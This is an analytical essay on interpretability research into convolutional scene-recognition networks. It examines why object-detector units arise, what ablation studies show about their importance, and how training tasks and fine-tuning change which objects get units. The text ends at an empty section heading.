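The most-informative count credits only the top object in each category, so an object that comes second adds nothing to its count. Suppose pillows are added to the example, appearing in 85% of bedrooms and nowhere else. They carry 0.59 bits of information, more than walls do. But the bed is a slightly better cue for every scene category that pillows help identify, so pillows have a count of zero. Walls have a count of one, because a picture without a wall is probably a street.

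A real network can also use objects other than the most informative one to recognize a scene. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes a modified AlexNet in which each unit has a direct weight for each scene, so one can rank the units by their importance to that scene. Units for sofas, tables and fireplaces were all important for living rooms, but the most-informative count would credit living rooms to only one of these objects.

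The missing description of the classifier in step 4 matters because different ways of scoring an object can produce different winners. For example, the best cue for an office among the four original objects depends on the scoring rule. The bed scores highest on information, because seeing a bed rules out an office. The stapler scores highest on the share of pictures with the object that are offices, at 100%. The wall scores highest on IoU, counted over whole pictures, because most offices have walls and very few have staplers. The table gives the number of scenes that each object wins under each rule.

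| Rule for choosing the best cue | Wall | Bed | Clock | Stapler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about whether the picture shows the scene | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of pictures with the object that show the scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IoU between pictures with the object and pictures of the scene | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The example exaggerates the problem. SUN has far more objects to choose from, and in real offices a desk would probably rank first under all three rules. But many of the 205 categories must be less clear-cut.

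Wins and bits also diverge as the number of categories grows. Suppose walls appear in 90% of pictures in half of the 205 categories and in 10% of pictures in the other half. They carry 0.53 bits because they distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but they probably win no category, since each indoor scene has a better cue. If windmills appear in 90% of the pictures in one category and nowhere else, they win that category but carry only 0.04 bits, because they are absent from 99.6% of all pictures.

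Bits are closer to what training rewards, because the error depends on the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Measured in bits, a wall unit provides as much information as about 14 windmill units, at least if the network has no other information. Ceilings and floors also indicate an indoor scene, so a wall unit adds less to a network that already detects them. The correlation of 0.84 is with wins, and the correlation with bits is unknown.

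### Which common objects have no unit?

The charts in the 2014 paper allow a rough check that doesn't rely on either correlation. One lists the 50 most frequent objects in SUN in order of frequency. Another lists the 52 kinds of object that have at least one pool5 unit. Only 21 objects are on both lists. (The true overlap may be 23, since the paper also shows results for paintings and sofas, which are missing from the chart of units.)

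Frequency predicts which objects have units well only at the top of the ranking. The 11 most frequent objects (wall, window, chair, building, floor, tree, ceiling lamp, cabinet, ceiling, person and plant) all have units, but only 10 of the next 39 do. Of the objects ranked 19th to 23rd (side table, table, bed, books and pillow), only the bed has a unit. These objects are close in rank, so frequency is unlikely to explain the difference.

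The number of units per object doesn't follow frequency closely either. The chart of units starts with building and seems to run from the most units to the fewest, with ties in alphabetical order. Grass is third, although it is only the 32nd most frequent object. Wall, the most frequent object, seems to have the same number of units as lighthouse, which isn't among the 50 most frequent. The last 29 names run alphabetically from bed to windmill, so these objects presumably have one unit each.

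The 31 objects that have units but are not in the top 50 include iceberg, lighthouse, phone booth, water tower and windmill. Frequency alone would not predict units for such rare objects. But like "skyscraper", these five are names of scene categories in Places, and a lighthouse is almost certain to be the best cue for the category "lighthouse". They fit the idea that units go to discriminative objects, but they are poor examples of objects the network discovered without labels. Mountain and sky, which are in the top 50, are category names too.

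Size could also explain part of the pattern. Many of the common objects without units are small, such as bottles, vases, plates, clocks and power outlets, while many of those with units fill much of a picture, such as sky, mountain, road, grass and ground. A power outlet may cover only a few pixels after the photograph is shrunk for AlexNet, leaving a unit little to respond to. But curtains, doors and rugs are large and have no unit on the chart, while desk lamps are small and have one. Still, size may be related to both unit counts and wins, and Zhou and colleagues did not control for it.

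### How much of each correlation could the other explain?

Frequent objects may have more units only because they tend to win more categories. Discriminative objects may likewise have more units only because they tend to be frequent. A partial correlation addresses this by removing the straight-line effect of a third variable from the two variables of interest and correlating what is left. It requires the correlation between object frequency and the most-informative count, which Zhou and colleagues don't report. Call it $x$. The partial correlation between unit counts and frequency, holding wins fixed, is

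$$r_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{0.54 - 0.84x}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.84^2)(1 - x^2)}}$$

and the partial correlation between unit counts and wins, holding frequency fixed, is

$$r_{\text{wins}} = \frac{0.84 - 0.54x}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.54^2)(1 - x^2)}}$$

If unit counts correlate 0.54 with one variable and 0.84 with the other, the correlation $x$ between those two variables must be between about 0 and 0.91.

| $x$ | Frequency, holding wins fixed | Wins, holding frequency fixed |
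|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | −0.41 | 0.81 |

The partial correlation for frequency depends almost entirely on $x$. It is zero when $0.84x = 0.54$, or $x = 0.643$, and negative when $x is larger. A negative value would mean that among objects that win the same number of categories, the more frequent ones have fewer units. But if $x$ is 0.2, frequency has a strong relationship with unit counts that wins cannot explain.

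The result for wins is much more stable. Setting the derivative of the second expression to zero shows that it is smallest at the same point, $x = 0.643$, where its value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84^2 - 0.54^2}{1 - 0.54^2}} \approx 0.76$$

If 0.54 and 0.84 are accurate, frequency cannot account for the relationship between wins and unit counts, whatever the missing number is. Frequency could still have a substantial effect of its own.

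Measurement error could shift these values, because the network was trained on Places but the object frequencies come from SUN. If frequencies in the two datasets correlate at 0.8, the correlation between unit counts and Places frequencies could be as high as 0.54/0.8, or 0.68. The minimum for wins would then fall from 0.76 to 0.68, which is still high.

### Sampling error and skewed counts

Zhou and colleagues plotted 50 objects. If they calculated the correlations from those same 50, the rough 95% confidence intervals are 0.31 to 0.71 for the 0.54 correlation and 0.73 to 0.91 for the 0.84 correlation. These intervals come from Fisher's method, which converts a correlation $r$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, treats the result as normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ (here $n = 50$), and converts the limits back.

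The intervals don't overlap, which supports the claim that wins predict unit counts better than frequency does. But they weaken the result from the partial correlations. If the true values were 0.71 for frequency and 0.73 for wins, the minimum partial correlation for wins would be only 0.24. Both values are unlikely to be at their least favourable limits, but the minimum of 0.76 is still less secure than the formula makes it look.

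Fisher's method also assumes that both variables follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, and these do not. On the chart of units, 29 of the 50 most frequent objects have no unit at all, while buildings have 15. A single extreme object can create a sizeable correlation. Suppose that among 49 objects there is no relationship between units and wins, and that one further object lies $a$ standard deviations above the average of the others on both. The correlation across all 50 is then

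$$r = \frac{a^2}{50 + a^2}$$

This correlation is 0.33 at $a = 5$ and 0.67 at $a = 10$. Buildings alone could produce a correlation of 0.84 only if they were 16 standard deviations above the rest, which is implausible, but buildings, trees and grass together might account for much of it. Zhou and colleagues could have tested this by leaving out the top few objects or by correlating ranks instead of counts.

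Frequency may also correlate less strongly with unit counts because its distribution is skewed. Under Zipf's law, the most frequent object is 50 times as common as the 50th, but one wouldn't expect it to have 50 times as many units. If each doubling of frequency added the same number of units, an ordinary correlation between unit counts and the raw frequencies of 50 such objects would be only about 0.84, not 1. (The correlation for wins is also 0.84, but this is a coincidence.) If the paper's 0.54 is an ordinary correlation with raw frequencies, it may understate how well frequency predicts the number of units.

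### SUN as a substitute for the training images

The 8,220 SUN images average about 40 per scene category, compared with nearly 12,000 in the Places training set. With 40 images, the best cue for a category can easily change by chance. If beds appear in 36 of 40 bedrooms and pillows in 34, another sample could well reverse the order, and pillows would win the bedroom category. These random errors would normally make the correlation with wins lower than it would be with more images.

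Translating the tags into SUN's names by hand could bias the result in either direction. SUN's 50 most frequent objects include both "book" and "books", as well as "table", "side table", "coffee table" and "desk". If a worker writes "table", it is unclear which of these the unit should count towards. These divisions also split the frequencies and the wins. If the four kinds of table had been merged, the merged object would have been more frequent and might have won categories that went to a chair or a lamp. Zhou and colleagues don't report how they made these choices or whether other reasonable choices would have changed the two correlations. There are also biases in labelling the units, such as a preference for broad names like "building".

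### Later comparisons of frequency and usefulness

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2014 comparison on a scene network, with or without the missing controls. The nearest later test is in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019), which examines convolutional networks that process text and have units that respond to particular words and phrases. As with objects in the Places network, some concepts had many units and others had few or none. In the last layer of a network trained to sort news articles by topic, the number of units for a concept correlated both with how often the concept occurred in the training text and with its effect on the training error.

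To measure that effect, the researchers replaced every occurrence of a concept $c$ with meaningless characters and recorded how much the error rose, averaged over all training sentences. This is closer to the training objective than the most-informative count is, because it uses the network's own error. But a sentence that does not contain the concept stays the same and contributes nothing. The average therefore splits into two factors:

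$$\text{effect of } c = (\text{share of sentences containing } c) \times (\text{average rise in error in those sentences})$$

A concept that appears in 20% of sentences and raises the error by 0.1 when hidden has the same effect, 0.02, as one that appears in 2% of sentences and raises the error by 1. Since frequency is a factor in the second predictor, both correlations could be high even if only frequency mattered. Correlating the number of units with the average rise in error per sentence containing the concept would have better separated the influence of frequency from that of the rise in error.

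*Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) comes closer to separating frequency from discriminativeness, though it concerns object recognition and measures importance instead of counting units. Its "visual concepts" are groups of image patches that produce similar patterns of activity across many of a network's units. Within an object class, a concept tended to be more important to recognition if it occurred more often, and less important if other classes had many similar concepts. George and colleagues' definition has the same two parts: common in one class and uncommon in the others. The result suggests that frequency within a class and rarity outside it both matter, whereas the 2014 study measured frequency across all scenes together.

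Calculating $x$ would not require training a new network. According to the slides that Hays reproduces, the Places network and the unit annotations were available for download. With those and the SUN annotations, someone could compute the correlation between frequency and wins, replace wins with bits, and add object size as a further control. A more demanding test would compare objects of similar frequency and size that differ in how many scenes they help to identify, as beds and clocks do in the example above.

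## Does the network use these units to tell scenes apart?

Neither correlation involves the network's answers, so the network could have a bed unit that contributed nothing to its decisions. If the network has a bed unit because beds help to identify bedrooms, disabling that unit should make it worse at recognising bedrooms but not most other scenes.

### Removing objects from the picture

The earliest evidence comes from a 2014 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed objects from SUN pictures, least important first, until the network got the scene wrong. They had first tried this with automatically outlined regions, then used SUN's hand-drawn outlines to count which objects remained.

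| Scene | Objects that remained, and how often |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | painting 81%, picture 58% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |

It is unlikely that three-quarters of amusement park pictures contain a carousel, so the percentages probably cover only pictures that had the object. They may also understate the value of objects that provide similar evidence. If either books or a bookcase is enough to identify a bookstore, the procedure can delete the books with little effect on the classification while the bookcase is still there. Removing the bookcase after that would have a much larger effect.

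This test shows that the network depends on something in the region of the bed, but not which units respond to it. Deleting a bed also deletes pillows, folds of cloth and long horizontal edges, which changes the responses of many units. A network that recognised beds from a pattern across 50 units, none of which would qualify as a bed detector, could produce the same 87%.

### Removing units from the network

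Bau and colleagues (2020) used ablation to test individual units in a VGG-16 network trained on 365 scene categories. They set the output of one unit in the last convolutional layer to zero, left everything else unchanged, and measured how much worse the network became at separating one scene category from all the others. Repeating this for each of the layer's 512 units gave them a ranking of units for every category.

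The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed whole groups of units, with the following results.

| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
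| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the network's accuracy on ski resorts and its accuracy on all other scenes. If we count its answer as "ski resort" only when that is its most probable label, it will almost never give that answer for other scenes, so its accuracy on them is nearly 100%. A balanced accuracy of 81.4% then means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. This falls to about 28% without the top four units and about 7% without the top 20.

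Accuracy also falls on scenes other than ski resorts. Each of the 365 categories has the same number of test pictures, so missing every ski resort would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points. The actual loss was 0.7 points, so more than half of it must have come from other scenes. One would expect this if the 20 units detect things such as snow and trees, which also help to identify other places.

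The pattern holds for the other categories too. Removing each category's top 20 units reduced balanced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points. Chance differences between units can't explain this, because Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on pictures the network had not seen.

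One limit of the experiment is that the researchers chose the 20 units by how much removing them hurt recognition of the scene, not by whether they matched an object. Every layer has 20 most important units for each scene, whether or not they detect anything people would recognise. The ablations therefore establish that a few units carry most of the evidence for a scene, and the units' labels show that at least the top four for ski resorts detect things that make sense for that scene.

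Second, the later layers were trained with these units in place, and Bau and colleagues did not retrain the network after removing them. They note that work on compressing networks has removed many units and recovered the overall accuracy by retraining. The results therefore concern what this trained network relies on, and don't establish that a network must have such units to recognise ski resorts.

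In another experiment in the same study, the researchers left every unit on and altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network classified it as a bedroom. The program that calculated the alteration used only the network's output, not information about what each unit detects. Even so, responses fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas where the picture contained none. Across 1,000 such pictures, the units whose responses changed most were those the researchers had found by ablation to be important to the original scene or the false one.

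### Units that matter to many scenes

Bau and colleagues found a result close to the 2014 correlation. For each unit, they counted the scene categories for which it was among the four most important units. With 365 categories and 512 units, the average count was just under three. Units with high counts matched named concepts more closely, as measured by IoU, than units with counts of zero or one.

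Like the most-informative count from 2014, this 2020 count is the number of scenes in which something ranks at or near the top. But it ranks units by the network's own errors, whereas the 2014 count ranks objects by how well human annotations of them predict the scene. The 2014 count predicts how many units an object has, and the 2020 count predicts how well a single unit fits an object.

The second result therefore doesn't follow from the first, and the two could even conflict. Suppose a network has 15 interchangeable building units. Removing one would do little harm because the other 14 would still respond, so it might be that none ranks in the top four for any scene, even if the group is essential. To test the 2014 claim directly, one would disable all the units for an object together and count the scenes for which accuracy drops most.

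Frequency is again a possible explanation, because trees appear in many kinds of scene, which gives a tree unit more chances to be important. A common object may also cover enough pixels to reach a high IoU, which is impossible for an object that covers very few. Bau and colleagues found that important units mostly respond more strongly in the scenes they support, so the network relies mainly on the presence of objects. The most-informative count may also include cases where an object's absence is informative, as when a missing wall suggests a street.

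### The dispute over selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had used ablation to argue, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, that units with a clear preference are not especially important. They studied three networks: a small one for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They scored each unit for class selectivity, the average-based index that Gale and colleagues later found misleading, then removed units one at a time and measured the rise in the network's overall error.

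A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it caused. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the digits network and −0.428 for the CIFAR-10 network, where more selective units mattered less. Most of that negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks by studying such units "may be misleading".

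In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They removed unit 115, a bed detector in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 categories lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs.

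For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category, so large losses aren't limited to the examples above. Picking the worst of 365 categories exaggerates the damage, since some category will do badly by chance. Suppose that removing a unit makes 3% of answers newly wrong and another 3% newly right, at random. With 200 test pictures per category, the change in each category would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, and the worst of the 365 would fall by roughly 5 points. Random variation of this size can't explain most of the losses over 10 points, let alone a 50-point loss.

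The researchers also removed random combinations of units by rotating the layer's responses into a new set of directions, setting one direction to zero and rotating back. This generally harmed the worst-hit category less than removing a single unit did, so the harm from removing a unit is not just the effect of deleting any part of the layer's information.

In the reply's most useful experiment on objects, Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting weights. They used the units of three copies to fit a simple classifier that took a unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts and predicted which scene would lose most from the unit's removal. On the 512 units of the other two copies, the classifier was right 38.67% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. Predictions from class selectivity were right 38.08% of the time, or for three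 fewer units. What a unit detects can therefore be used to predict which scene depends on it much better than chance, even in a network the classifier was not fitted to.

### Why the two sides got different answers

The measures differ in two ways, one of which is whether they use overall accuracy or accuracy in each category. In the scene network, Zhou and colleagues confirmed that class selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-hit category well. IoU predicts that damage less strongly, and they infer that units matching a concept contribute to many scenes. This agrees with the result about the top four units.

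This difference doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. That network has only ten categories, so a 23-point fall in accuracy on one of them would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which would be easy to notice. Redundancy is a more likely explanation. The last three layers have 512 units each for ten categories, so many units can carry the same information, and the others remain when one is removed. The AlexNet has 256 units in conv5 for 365 scenes, which leaves less room for redundancy.

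The other difference is between a preference for a class and a preference for an object. Morcos and colleagues are explicit that they did not measure selectivity for features other than the classes themselves. In a network trained on scenes, this matters a great deal. Take an ideal tree unit that gives the same average response in $m$ of the $C$ scene categories and none in the rest. Its class selectivity is

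$$\frac{1 - \frac{m-1}{C-1}}{1 + \frac{m-1}{C-1}} = \frac{C-m}{C+m-2}$$

With 365 categories, a unit for an object found in five of them scores 0.98 on the index, while a unit for an object found in 100 scores only 0.57. A unit that is useful in many scenes therefore scores lower, even if it detects its object perfectly. Morcos and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating their tests with mutual information, which can be high for a unit that carries information about several classes, and got similar results. But their networks were trained to classify digits and objects, not scenes.

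Gale and colleagues also attribute part of the disagreement to how selectivity was measured, since the 2014 study used each unit's top 60 images and Morcos and colleagues used average responses.

### Training a network to avoid selective units

Ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training objective. They added a second term to the usual prediction error:

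$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} - \alpha \, \mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the pressure on selectivity. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it.

In a network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. The researchers also checked whether the selectivity had moved from single units to combinations of units, and concluded that training had mostly suppressed it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), which reviews these results, calls single-unit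 class selectivity a possible "red herring".

These experiments are a serious objection to the view that a classifier needs selective units, but they bear less directly on object units in scene networks. The penalty applies to selectivity for the training classes, which in a scene network are scenes. A tree unit that responded in 200 of 365 scene classes would have a selectivity of 0.29, so the network might keep that unit and still satisfy much of the penalty. Penalizing units' IoU with objects would test the role of object units more directly.

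In their 2018 reply, Zhou and colleagues trained the scene AlexNet with dropout on conv5, which switches off a random half of the units at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them always being present. Far fewer units matched concepts, and removing any single unit did much less damage, but accuracy fell by only 2%. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage from removing single units, with almost no loss of accuracy. So a network can recognise scenes nearly as well when its evidence is spread across more units, and the ordinary AlexNet depends on its bed unit partly because of how it was trained.

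How much selective units matter also depends on their depth and the stage of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examined a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Class selectivity rose in all layers during the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers, where selective units mattered more during those first passes than later. Suppressing selectivity from the start impaired learning, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing the most selective units did more damage than removing random ones. Ranadive and colleagues removed units cumulatively, which left fewer spare units to compensate. This may be why they found an effect in late layers where Morcos and colleagues,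 who removed one unit at a time, found none. The object units of the 2014 study are in the last convolutional layer, so this evidence suggests that they matter.

### Evidence from 2026

Recent work mostly treats the two 2018 results as answers to different questions. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes one as a test of overall performance and the other as a test of accuracy on particular classes, then examines the importance of individual weights. Several new ablation studies find damage concentrated in particular categories, but none repeats the scene experiments.

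*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that disabling an audio model's units specific to angry and happy speech lowered accuracy on those two emotions, with only minor changes for the others. Disabling 26 units that classical music and jazz share improved recognition of country and pop. Such improvements can also hide a unit's effect in average accuracy. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model that groups similar units. Suppressing its most face-selective units impaired face recognition, while suppressing the regions for bodies, scenes or objects left face recognition almost intact.

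Of these, *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) comes closest to the 2014 question. It ranks the units of an image classifier by how strongly each is tied to one region of a picture, in this case the tail of a Birman cat. The class probability was 0.61 after the researchers removed the 70% of units most tied to the tail, 0.83 after they removed 70% at random, and 0.88 after they removed the 70% least tied to it. The ranking came from a single picture but also worked for other pictures of the same class.

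## Do different objects get units when the training task changes?

The ablation results show that a trained scene network relies on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms. Neither these results nor a correlation calculated within one network shows that the unit exists because the network was trained to name scenes, since another network might develop a bed unit from the same photographs while learning a different task. Researchers can test this by changing the training task and checking whether different objects get units. They have done so many times since 2014, but they usually changed something else too, such as the images, the network's design or the form of its input.

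### Training on scenes and training on objects

The 2014 comparison of the Places and ImageNet networks uses the same network design for both. Zhou and colleagues report that the objects detected at pool5 in the ImageNet network tend to follow ImageNet's categories, many of which are animals. That network has units for dogs and several for parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs.

We would expect this if the task determined which objects get units, but the two networks were trained on different pictures as well as different labels. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, so dog units would also appear if units simply formed for the most frequent objects in the training pictures. Labels and pictures are hard to separate in datasets like these because their makers collect the pictures by searching for the category names.

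In 2017, Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and found that training on Places produced detectors for more distinct concepts than training on ImageNet. They attribute this to scenes containing several objects. The measure probably favours Places, though. Fifteen dog units count as one distinct concept if they all match the label "dog", and many of the labelled objects in Broden come from ADE, a collection of scene pictures. The crowd workers' labels from 2014 don't have these problems and also identified more object units in the Places network, so the direction of the difference is probably right.

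### Tasks that need no human labels

In self-supervised training, a program derives the correct answers from the data itself. It can cut a picture into tiles, shuffle them and train the network to work out the original arrangement, or remove a region and train the network to fill it in. In tasks that use video, the network might predict how the camera moved, put frames in order or follow a patch from one frame to the next.

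The 2017 work compared 12 self-supervised networks, 11 of which used AlexNet or a close variant. At conv5 they had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors, and none had as many distinct detectors as an AlexNet trained on 365 scene categories. Two of them had some detectors for objects and parts. One was trained to predict the sound that accompanied a video frame, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars may help it do this. The other was trained to solve the tile puzzles, which may require matching the parts of an object.

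These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the units. If the puzzle network had contained mostly texture detectors, they could have explained that too, by saying that textures help to match the edges of neighbouring tiles. Different research groups also trained the networks on different pictures and videos, so the task is only one of several possible reasons for the differences.

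The researchers used an AlexNet with random weights as an untrained baseline. Even without training, a unit responds more strongly to some patches than to others, and its strongest responses may fall mainly on one colour or texture by chance. A match that also occurs in an untrained network is not evidence about any training task. The baseline therefore matters most for the texture detectors that dominate the self-supervised networks. The researchers plot its result but don't discuss it, so it's unclear from their account how many of those detectors required training.

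### Learning from sound

Owens, Wu and colleagues introduced the sound-prediction network in *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning* (2016) and expanded their account in *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017). They took 1.8 million frames from 360,000 Flickr videos and summarised a few seconds of sound around each frame in 502 numbers describing properties such as the average loudness at each pitch. They then used a standard clustering procedure to sort these summaries into 30 groups of similar sounds, and trained the network to predict a frame's group from the picture alone. The groups had no names, and the training data did not identify the objects in the frames.

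The researchers counted object units using an adapted version of the 2014 method. A unit qualified if at least 60% of the 60 frames that activated it most contained the same object.

| Training task | Object units among the 256 at conv5 |
|---|---|
| Naming scenes (Places) | 117 |
| Predicting sound | 91 |
| Tracking patches through video | 72 |
| Predicting camera movement | 27 |

The kinds of object differed too. In the sound network, 49 of the 91 object units (54%) responded to things with a characteristic sound, such as people, babies and waterfalls. In the Places network, only 26 of 117 did (22%). The tracking network's units responded mostly to grass, ground and water. Another network, trained to predict the relative positions of patches from a picture, had many units that responded to position instead of objects, including one for the upper-left corner of the image. Such a unit could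 well help the network predict where patches belong, though it is useless for naming scenes.

The sound network may have units for people because people make sounds, or because it trained on home videos, which contain many people and babies. The Places network did not train on home videos. One of the researchers decided which objects have a characteristic sound after looking at the videos in which the units responded, which could have biased the decision. The detector totals aren't fully comparable either, since the sound network used batch normalisation, which reduced the number of detectors in the scene AlexNet. Owens and colleagues add that the other self-supervised networks may represent objects through combinations of units, which this method would miss.

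They also used the same clustering method to train a network on AudioSet, a different collection of videos with a lot of music. This network had many units for musical instruments. The task was again to predict a group of similar sounds, but both the pictures and the sounds had changed. Knowing that a network was trained to predict sound is therefore not enough to predict which objects will get units.

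### Colourisation and captioning

One of the 12 self-supervised networks learned to add colour to grey pictures, and almost none of its units matched a colour. Bau and colleagues hypothesised from this that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. The longer version of the study says the result "suggests" this.

A simpler explanation is that the network's input is grey. A grey picture records only brightness, so red and green patches of equal brightness give the network identical input, and no unit could distinguish them directly, whatever the task. A unit could still match the label "green" indirectly by responding to grass, but it would probably match "grass" better.

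The task explanation doesn't obviously predict the near absence of colour units. The network has to produce colour, so one might expect it to have units for the colours it is about to assign. To separate the effect of the task from that of the grey input, one could train a network to name scenes from grey pictures. If it also had almost no colour units, the input alone would be enough to explain their absence. The colourising network's many texture detectors are better evidence for an effect of the task, since the texture of grass or wood is a good clue to its colour.

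Captioning gave the opposite result, with many object detectors. Zhou and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, together with a second network that turned its output into sentences. They used COCO, a set of pictures with five written descriptions each. Both the pictures and the network design differ from those of the self-supervised AlexNets. The captions also name objects. To produce "a dog sleeps on a sofa", a network has to give the words "dog" and "sofa" a high probability, so this training did include object labels, although nobody marked where the objects were. The many object units fit the view that the objective shapes features, but we can't tell from them whether objects would get units if people had not named them.

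### When object units appear

The 2017 work also followed a Places AlexNet during training. Object and part detectors began to appear at conv5 after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps, or roughly 3% of the run. Each step used 256 pictures, so the network had processed about 2.6 million by then, slightly more than one pass through its training set. Some detectors appeared earlier, such as unit 138, which already matched snowy mountains at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first pass.

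The researchers found no evidence that units generally shift from one type of concept to another during training, such as from textures to objects. Some units did change from one object to another. Units 74 and 108 both matched roads at first, but unit 74 later became a car detector and unit 108 an airplane detector. Cars usually stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so a unit that responds to a grey, flat surface already separates many pictures with these vehicles from pictures without them.

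*Shape or Texture* (2021) reports a clearer sequence. It examines 18 snapshots of a 50-layer ResNet taken over 90 passes through ImageNet, and estimates how much of each layer's representation encodes texture and how much encodes shape. The network is very sensitive to texture at the start, and shape becomes more important as training continues. Both results can be right, because the later study measured whole layers of a different network and compared textures with shapes rather than with objects. Its snapshots are also about five passes apart, too far to show changes during the first pass, when object units began to appear in the Places network.

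### Retraining a network on a different task

In most comparisons, the units of one network have no counterparts in the other, so researchers can only compare totals. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same units through a change of task. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it (fine-tuning) on 365 scene categories. They also fine-tuned a scene network on ImageNet. They recorded the concept that each conv5 unit matched before and after fine-tuning.

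When the training task changed from classifying objects to classifying scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept and 117 changed. Unit 15 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. Units 136 and 144 changed from detecting dogs to detecting horses and cows, which appear in scene categories such as "pasture" and "corral". The researchers then sorted the 117 changed units by what their old and new concepts had in common.

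| Similarity between old and new concept | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear pattern | 8 |

The first three rows account for 96 of the 117 units (82%), so a unit usually moved to something that looked similar, even when it was a completely different kind of thing.

This is probably because training changes the weights only in small steps. A unit for white dogs responds to white patches with a fine texture, so it probably responds a little to falling water from the start. A small change to its weights is enough to strengthen that response, which helps the network recognise waterfalls. A unit for dark, round wheels would have to change much more to detect waterfalls. The intermediate labels of unit 15 fit this explanation, since it matched "white" and "crystalline" before its final label, "waterfall".

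The starting point therefore affects which unit comes to detect waterfalls, but it's less clear how much it affects whether any unit does. The scene-trained AlexNet in the 2018 ablation study also had a waterfall unit, which suggests that the scene task produces one from different starting points. Horses and cows would be a better test, because waterfalls are also a scene category and a unit for them is unsurprising. If networks trained on scenes from random weights rarely had units for these animals, that would suggest that fine-tuning produced them only because there were dog units to convert.

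The 139 units that kept their concepts are also hard to interpret. Many may detect textures, colours or parts that are useful for both tasks, and the researchers don't report how many were object detectors. If most were object detectors that still responded to dogs in a network that now classified scenes, the network's starting point would matter a great deal. But if most detected wood or brickwork, they would have survived because the new task needs them.

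Two controls would have made the experiment more informative. The first is to continue training on ImageNet for the same number of steps, which would have shown how many of the 117 changes would have happened without a new task. Some units probably change their best label during any further training, because two labels with nearly equal IoU can easily swap places. The second is to sort randomly paired concepts in the same way, which would have shown how often people see a resemblance between concepts paired by chance. People can find some resemblance between almost any two things.

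The reverse experiment, from scenes to objects, gave a similar total, with 135 units keeping their concept. Several of the others became dog detectors, including one that had matched hair. The number of distinct object detectors slowly fell during this training, while in the network that moved from objects to scenes it first fell and then rose. In both directions, units shifted towards the subject matter of the new task, though about half kept their original concept. Since the pictures changed along with the labels, we can't tell from fine-tuning which of the two caused the shift.

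### Object units without scene labels

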